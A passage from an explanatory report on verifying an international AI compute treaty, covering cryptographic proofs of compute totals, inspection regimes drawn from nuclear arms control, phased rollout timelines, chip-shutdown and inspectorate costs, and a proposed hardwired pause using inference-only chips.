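| The inspected party only | models, training code and customers' messages |

Machines in a sealed room would still check samples of the material in the last row, but release only the result.

The public needs to see some figures because voters and legislators will have to support the agreement for years. Publishing the names of flagged sites would be unfair, since most flags will be false but would still lower some companies' share prices.

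Baker and colleagues note that declarations of who owns which chips aren't as directly useful to competitors, so states can share them more widely. The addresses are still sensitive because they would help an enemy choose targets. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would receive everything the technical body knows, so the second and third rows would be the same for them.

### Proving a total without showing the jobs

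A state may want to prove how much computation it used without revealing what it was for. Cryptographic commitments can do this if they allow others to add up hidden numbers. The operator takes the size of a job, x, adds a secret random number, r, and calculates

code = g^x × h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, and the arithmetic used makes it easy to calculate the code but impractical to work back to x. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents (g^4 × g^7 = g^11), so the operator can multiply the codes of all its jobs to get a code for their total.

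Suppose three jobs took 4, 7 and 2 units of computation. The operator gives the inspector the three codes, the total of 13 and the sum of the three random numbers. The inspector uses the last two figures to calculate the code for 13, then compares it with the product of the three codes. If they match, the total is right, and the inspector has learnt nothing else about the individual jobs.

The operator could still cheat by adding an imaginary job of −5 units, which would reduce the total to 8. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out without revealing the numbers. The operator could prove that every hidden number lies between zero and 10^22 FLOP, the size above which a training run needs permission. Some cryptocurrencies already use proofs of this kind to hide payments, and an ordinary computer can produce one in a fraction of a second.

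If the ledger's totals are consistent, that proves only that the operator added up its own figures correctly. The operator may have declared 4 units for a job that took 400, or left a job out. Inspectors still need chip counts and re-execution to check the figures against what the chips did.

Proving the training itself would be more convincing, but this is still impractical. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call it "prohibitively expensive" for the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

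Liang and colleagues instead have the developer prove how the finished model scored on a test. The auditor chooses a type of test and an acceptable range of scores, and the developer commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed model achieved the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times come from separate measurements of the operations rather than one complete proof.

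The method is fast because the amount of work doesn't depend on how long the training took. For the same reason, it can't show whether the developer kept to a compute limit. But it could help inspectors notice a model that scores far better than others with the same declared training compute, which would be a good reason for a query.

Proofs of inference have gaps too. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass them with little computation. An operator might fill the record with these proofs and use the time saved for training. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes known limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that relies on outside resources, even when privacy doesn't matter. These limits could affect AI agents that consult databases while they work.

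### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect seven suspicious sites a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

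Daley retells this dispute in the national security magazine War on the Rocks as a warning to designers of AI treaties. The numbers three and seven reflected how much uncertainty and spying each government would accept, not a measurement by any instrument. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and one was a test. Three random inspections would have had a 4% chance of finding it, and seven a 10% chance. If seismologists could have narrowed the list to ten, the chances would have been 30% and 70%. Better seismology would have made the four extra inspections more valuable, but it couldn't have settled whether a 70% chance was enough.

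His main argument, from August 2026, is that verification problems make each other worse. The access that reassures one government also shows it how quickly its rival can assemble chips, where the bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. If the rival restricts access for this reason, the first government still has doubts and demands even more access.

The conflict is particularly difficult with technology that has both civilian and military uses, the subject of Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*. Daley draws on their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise from outside, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to go inside and may see trade secrets. Inspectors of data centres would have the same problem.

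AI analysis should help catch violations that people would miss, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. A series of harmless-looking totals may reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images and job advertisements. A government also has to worry about what future AI systems will find in the data it hands over today.

The most developed reply is that software can check secret data and release only the answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that this is safer than sending people, who remember what they see. Both sides can examine the software in advance and confirm that it keeps only what it needs. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They inspected code together and ran it on private data from several organisations. This approach also protects the inspectors'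 secrets, such as test questions about biological weapons, and stops developers from preparing for the test.

This demonstration relied on security features in ordinary AI chips. Harack thinks these features are good enough for commercial secrets, but he wouldn't rely on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he again suggests the jointly overseen data centre he and his colleagues proposed in 2025.

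Limiting the answers also limits what better analysis can extract. If 500 sites each give one yes or no every 90 days, the inspectorate receives about 2,000 bits a year, roughly the information in two sentences of text, and no future AI could recover a model's parameters from that. But every query about a flagged site releases more information, as do meters and visits. Daley wants experts to measure such leaks, including what repeated questions reveal, and to give the inspected party a record of what inspectors collected. Researchers have tested a way to measure and reduce leaks, but only in six limited tasks, not across a whole treaty. This method also wouldn't restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

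So Harack and colleagues have a good answer to the leaks, but not to the political half of the problem. They list how certain a government must be among the political choices. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and the two camps disagreed about how much it mattered. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise present every imaginable trick as proof that verification can't work. Daley suggests that experts from both sides test such tricks together before positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

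### Measuring how strict verification is

Governments could also compare a proposed AI treaty with earlier agreements. In *Trust but Quantify*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre's April 2026 research sprint, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends most on the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access. It also reflects whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically, whether the treaty provides for national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

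START scores highest with 58.7, followed by New START with 56.8 and the INF Treaty with 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention gets only 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but there are many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the top treaties scored highest because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

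The scores describe what treaties contain, not how well they work. New START kept its high score after Russia stopped admitting inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty gets 17.4, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention, although it lets its main members inspect any station at any time and the convention has no standing inspection system. The weights are also a matter of judgement, so Wan and colleagues let users change them in an online tool. A negotiator could use the six variables as a checklist, but shouldn't rely on the total.

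For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and automatic triggers to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. That may be realistic, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP needs deep access as well.

### When leaders explain the evidence away

People have to interpret the evidence that all these methods produce. A president who wants to preserve a trade deal can call 32 missing chips a clerical error. A regulator who has worked closely with a company for years may believe a weak explanation. Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, imagines several failures in which the monitoring works, but officials are too deferential or leaders convince themselves that they should go ahead.

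Leaders can also read too much into the evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Factual reports should therefore include innocent explanations that inspectors couldn't rule out, and any inspector's reasons for disagreeing with the conclusion.

Automatic consequences would make it harder to ignore a report. If chips remained unexplained after 21 days, stricter monitoring could begin unless every council member voted to stop it. The accused state couldn't block the monitoring alone, and a leader who wanted to overlook the problem would have to do so on the record. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule, under which its members adopt a ruling unless all of them agree to reject it. But the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so since December 2019 there have been too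 few to hear appeals.

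## Setting up the regime: order, time and cost

A ledger can be used to help judge compliance only after people have filled and tested it, and the MIRI draft leaves little time for this. Article V gives each state 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared sites. A twelve-week course for inspectors would take 84 of those days, so a government that began hiring on day 1 would have about five weeks left when its first inspectors finished training. Much of the work therefore has to be done before the treaty takes effect.

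### From preparation to full verification

The following table shows one possible sequence. The dates for the count follow the MIRI draft, and the other times are illustrative.

| Phase | Time | What happens | What a rival can be fairly sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | two years before the treaty takes effect | agencies estimate where chips are, engineers test equipment, inspectors train | very little |
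| First declarations | days 1 to 30 | states declare their sites, and inspectors watch the exits of the largest | no chips are leaving the largest sites |
| Baseline count | to day 100 for clusters above 100 H100-equivalents, to year 2 for the many smaller ones | inspectors compare chips with the register | nearly all declared chips are present |
| Interim monitoring | from day 1, for several years | chips stay off or run under close watch | nobody is training a frontier model at a declared site |
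| Full use verification | when the equipment is ready | network taps and re-execution check the declared work | nobody is exceeding 10^24 FLOP at a declared site |

The Chemical Weapons Convention had a much longer preparation phase. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. In between, a preparatory commission wrote procedures and trained inspectors. Four years is a long time in AI, but negotiators could create a similar commission that starts work on the day of signing.

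Scher and colleagues want domestic authorities to know the location of every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before their proposed treaty takes effect. Companies that expect a treaty could install cameras and bandwidth limiters themselves, so that inspectors would only have to check them. States would need secure halls for chips that have to be moved, and building the halls may take longer than finding the chips.

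The draft gives conflicting deadlines for the count. Article V requires every covered cluster to be counted within 120 days, but Appendix D, which explains how to find the chips, has a slower timetable. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents come under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest, down to 16 H100-equivalents, take until the second year. Large clusters come first because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, and they contain most of the chips.

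The slower timetable is more realistic, but it gives undeclared clusters more time to train models. An undeclared cluster of 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten months at 40% utilisation, or in less than four on MIRI's assumptions. In a month, it could exceed the limit for post-training an older model. Appendix D reduces this risk by requiring owners to report all covered clusters to their own government from day 1, so the long search is mainly for clusters that owners don't report.

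In Appendix C, Scher and colleagues outline a gradual start in six stages, without dates. A joint declaration and research on verification come first, followed by yearly exchanges of confidential information. In stage three, the United States and China negotiate limits and test ways to verify chip use. The treaty takes effect only in stage four. The last two stages are learning to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

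This order lets both governments see whether the equipment works before they depend on it. But developers may keep training larger models throughout the first three stages, and Scher and colleagues warn that their treaty could become inadequate if AI advances too far. Plan A carries a similar risk. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two powers in that scenario reach an agreement in 2029 but don't pause frontier development until 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts.

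### Switching chips off or watching them run

If the limits take effect before the monitoring equipment is ready, governments will have to switch off the chips in the meantime, let them run under heavy human inspection, or accept that inspectors will miss some violations.

Switching the chips off gives the strongest assurance, because a meter reliably shows whether a hall is drawing power. It is also extremely expensive. At a rent of $2 an hour for each H100, a site with 100,000 of them would lose $4.8 million a day. Switching off the world's stock at the end of 2025, about 22 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures, would cost about $127 billion over 120 days. These figures count only the rent. Hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on AI would also have losses, and voters would notice the disruption within hours.

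Heavy inspection costs far less than keeping the site off. Starting pay for 20 inspectors is about $2.1 million a year, less than the site would lose in half a day of shutdown. The inspectors could read job logs, watch staff load approved models and have the fastest cables between racks removed. Still, the site could complete a banned run in only seven hours, and a government could order the operator to falsify the logs. Scher and colleagues therefore combine the two options and would keep chips off only where inspectors can't verify their use.

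Weaker assurance may be acceptable if the parties say clearly what inspectors can and can't detect. A frontier-scale training run would occupy 100,000 H100s for about three months, so inspectors who live at the site would have plenty of time to notice it. The parties could keep the legal limit at 10^24 FLOP but promise at first to detect only frontier-scale runs, then extend the promise to smaller runs as taps and re-execution improve. In the meantime, a state could secretly complete many smaller runs, for instance to test new training methods.

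AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, as a stopgap, American companies could be required to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers until the government has rules that allow training to resume. This would suit an international agreement too, because inspectors can check an approved model's answers much more easily than they can check training. It would also keep companies from using their best models for their own research. A sensible compromise would be to let large sites run on these terms and keep chips off at sites that have no inspectors yet, which would give owners a reason to want inspectors soon.

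### How long the equipment will take

The length of the interim phase depends on engineers, and their estimates depend on whom the equipment has to withstand.

| Equipment | Published time | Who might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the location, users and use of exported chips | about one year (Avellar and Grunewald) | buyers and smugglers evading American rules |
| Network taps with re-execution | installation in weeks or months, as a design goal (Cankaya) | hostile governments with the best hackers |
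| Jointly overseen data centre for secret evidence | a few years, with serious government effort (Harack and colleagues) | rival states |
| Security mechanisms in chips | months for weaker versions, two to five years for ideal ones (Aarne and colleagues) | capable states that would suffer badly if caught |

Cankaya wants engineers to be able to install a finished network tap system quickly. Nobody has finished one, and his goal doesn't include the time needed to develop it.

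Scher and colleagues take their figures for chips from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. They knew of no significant progress since then, so in 2025 they still expected the ideal versions of the new mechanisms to take another two to five years. Aarne and colleagues estimate that replacing the chips in data centres might then take four years. Scher and colleagues think engineers could instead retrofit old chips in one to two years, provided the register already shows where they are. The total is three to seven years with retrofitting and six to nine with new chips, so a treaty that took effect in 2027 might rely on people and switched-off chips into the 2030s.

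The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers verification already possible on a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive, using security features in Nvidia's recent chips. It expects extremely sensitive work to require serious investment in data centre security. Inspectors could therefore begin with commercial services while military sites stayed switched off or waited for better equipment.

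The engineering teams are still small. A verification workshop in May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), brought together just over 100 researchers and engineers. That summer, the pilots by Amodo and Lucid still covered only one or a few racks, making them far smaller than a site with 3,125 racks. Amodo was working separately on memory wiping and power analysis.

Amodo also needs governments and companies to decide what they want to prove. Some tools can support several claims, but others support only one, for example that a group of chips is doing no training or that it runs a particular tested model. Engineers could lose a year perfecting a tool for a claim that the eventual treaty doesn't include.

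### The hardwired pause

The interim phase becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, because factories keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that even if both sides comply, their compute keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.25-fold a year and a secret project always controls the same small share, a training run that takes the project a year at the start of the pause would take about six days after five years.

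In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan to enforce a pause through chip design. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained this "hardwired pause" to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. These leave out or restrict operations that training needs, so even a large number of them would be impractical for training. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. The researchers have in mind a pause of about ten years that includes both the United States and China.

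The plan would change the inspectors' work considerably:

| Task | While old chips remain | After they are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and counting chips that can train | as in any other pause | only hidden stocks and permitted research sites |
| Checking what chips compute | needed at every site with old chips | hardly needed at ordinary data centres |
| Checking factories | every new chip design and all production | the main task |
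| Certifying destruction | a very large job | almost none |

Using inference-only chips in ordinary data centres would remove the hardest task there, telling training from inference. If 80 of these chips went missing, nobody could use them to train a forbidden model.

The factories would need more thorough inspection than under the MIRI draft, where inspectors mainly have to count the chips that leave. Here they would also have to confirm that chips of a given design can't train models and that the finished chips match the design. They could pick chips at random, dismantle some and try to train a small model on the others. A new factory would be hard to equip in secret because, as the researchers write in Mint, each of ASML's most advanced lithography machines travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than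 those already sold, though it warns that a new way of making chips without huge factories could change this.

Retiring the old stock would be slow. If owners replaced the equivalent of 22 million H100s over five years, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of about 12,000 H100-equivalents a day. Until all the old chips were gone, the regime would still need a chip register and some way to check how they were used. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are not yet solid, but he argues that they don't have to be perfect, because GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. That is reassuring for a pause at the frontier, but it doesn't help much with a limit as low as the MIRI draft's.

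Some inference-only chips already exist. The Canadian company Taalas, which AMD has agreed to buy, permanently builds a trained model's parameters into its chips. Analysts in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* see inflexibility as the main drawback, because a customer whose model becomes obsolete must also replace the hardware. The Berkeley researchers reply that a pause would make such chips more attractive, since new models would no longer replace old ones every few months.

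But inflexibility would also be a safety problem, because if someone discovered a dangerous flaw in a model, its developer couldn't correct the parameters in chips already in use. Taalas can change a model by altering two metal layers, but only before the chips leave the factory. Programmable inference chips would avoid this problem, but they could be used to help train a model in secret. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation is inference, done as the model attempts tasks. A cheat could run this part on the inference chips and update the parameters on a small hidden stock of old ones. Chips that accept only approved models would prevent this if their security held.

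In September, competitors of the leading companies raised a different objection, which applies to any general freeze. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He fears that a freeze would let whoever is ahead today dominate the market. According to the hardwired pause proposal itself, leading developers could become privileged monopolists without regulation. The plan might even strengthen such a monopoly, because the developer of a model built into millions of chips can't lose its customers until the chips wear out.

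In June, Hahn objected in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention* that Anthropic's idea of a pause had no criteria for ending it. The hardwired pause would last about ten years, but it also lacks criteria for ending. Governments that wanted to resume early would first have to start making training chips again, and those that wanted to continue would have to agree on a reason. Under the plan, training-capable chips could stay in internationally governed "preserves" for declared scientific research, where inspectors would still need all the tools for checking training.

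### What it would cost each year

The budget below is for 1,000 inspectors and 50 sites with 100,000 H100s each, without a hardwired pause. It spreads the cost of equipment over five years.

| Item | Assumption | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 970 at $107,000, 30 specialists at $1 million | 134 |
| Headquarters staff | 1,000 at $107,000 | 107 |
| Benefits | 30% of ordinary pay | 63 |
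| Seals, cameras, meters and scanners | $13 million per site | 130 |
| Taps and re-execution | 1% of the value of the chips | 300 |
| Laboratories | three at $25 million | 75 |
| Travel | $10,000 for each of 2,000 staff | 20 |
| **Total** | | **829** |

The cost of taps and re-execution is the most uncertain. Five million H100s at $30,000 each are worth $150 billion, and the table uses Cankaya's target of 1% of that value. At his upper limit of 10%, taps and re-execution would cost $3 billion a year, raising the total to about $3.5 billion. During the interim phase, before this equipment exists, the total would be about $530 million.

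Existing inspectorates cost much less. In the mid-2020s, the IAEA spent about €160 million a year on safeguards from its regular budget, plus voluntary contributions from member states. The OPCW's annual budget was about €80 million and the CTBTO's was about $130 million. An AI inspectorate of this size would cost roughly twice as much as all three together, mainly because it would keep people and equipment at its sites permanently.

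Fifty such sites would also hold less than a quarter of the chips that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Covering all 22 million H100-equivalents would take 220 sites of the same size. If every cost except the laboratories' grew in proportion, the budget would be about $3.4 billion, even with taps at 1%.

These sums are small for the industry. At $2 an hour, the 5 million H100s would earn about $88 billion a year in rent, so a budget of $829 million is less than 1% of that. Hahn argues that states are far less willing to accept the burdens of verification than they were in nuclear arms control. If he is right, the reason is more likely to be the loss of secrecy and, in America's case, of a technological lead than the inspectorate's budget.

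### What governments have prepared

Governments can do much of the early work without deciding whether they want a pause. Appendix B of the MIRI draft lists steps they could take now, such as tracking chips, funding research on security mechanisms and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 resembles such a hotline. The American export authorities could start tracking chips under existing rules. Avellar and Grunewald designed their checks for export controls, but they expect the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

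The most detailed recent list for the United States comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Several of its 23 recommendations concern verification. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes, provide shared hardware for testing them and run prize competitions with philanthropic money. The consortium would also coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would set up their own programmes. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its help.

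A test in a complete data centre would be particularly useful, because most equipment has so far worked only on single chips or racks. It would show how often honest operators set off alarms and what the system costs. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, about a tenth of the illustrative inspectorate's budget.

IFP wants governments to define in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, and to encourage companies that start doing such research to move resources elsewhere. It doesn't propose a pause, and AI might still improve much faster than today. This makes the recommendations easier to adopt, since politicians who oppose a slowdown can still support the test sites. But IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend America's lead. China may be less willing to open its data centres to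 a country that is trying to keep it behind, although Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return.

IFP would use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and prepare verification measures. Bessent described a narrower agenda for November, covering the warning channel and an exchange of practices for testing and controlling models. Those talks could build working relationships between officials, but they wouldn't establish how many chips either country has. As a modest next step, each government could give the other a confidential list of its ten largest data centres, which satellites can probably see already, and invite a few engineers to test a power meter at one of them.
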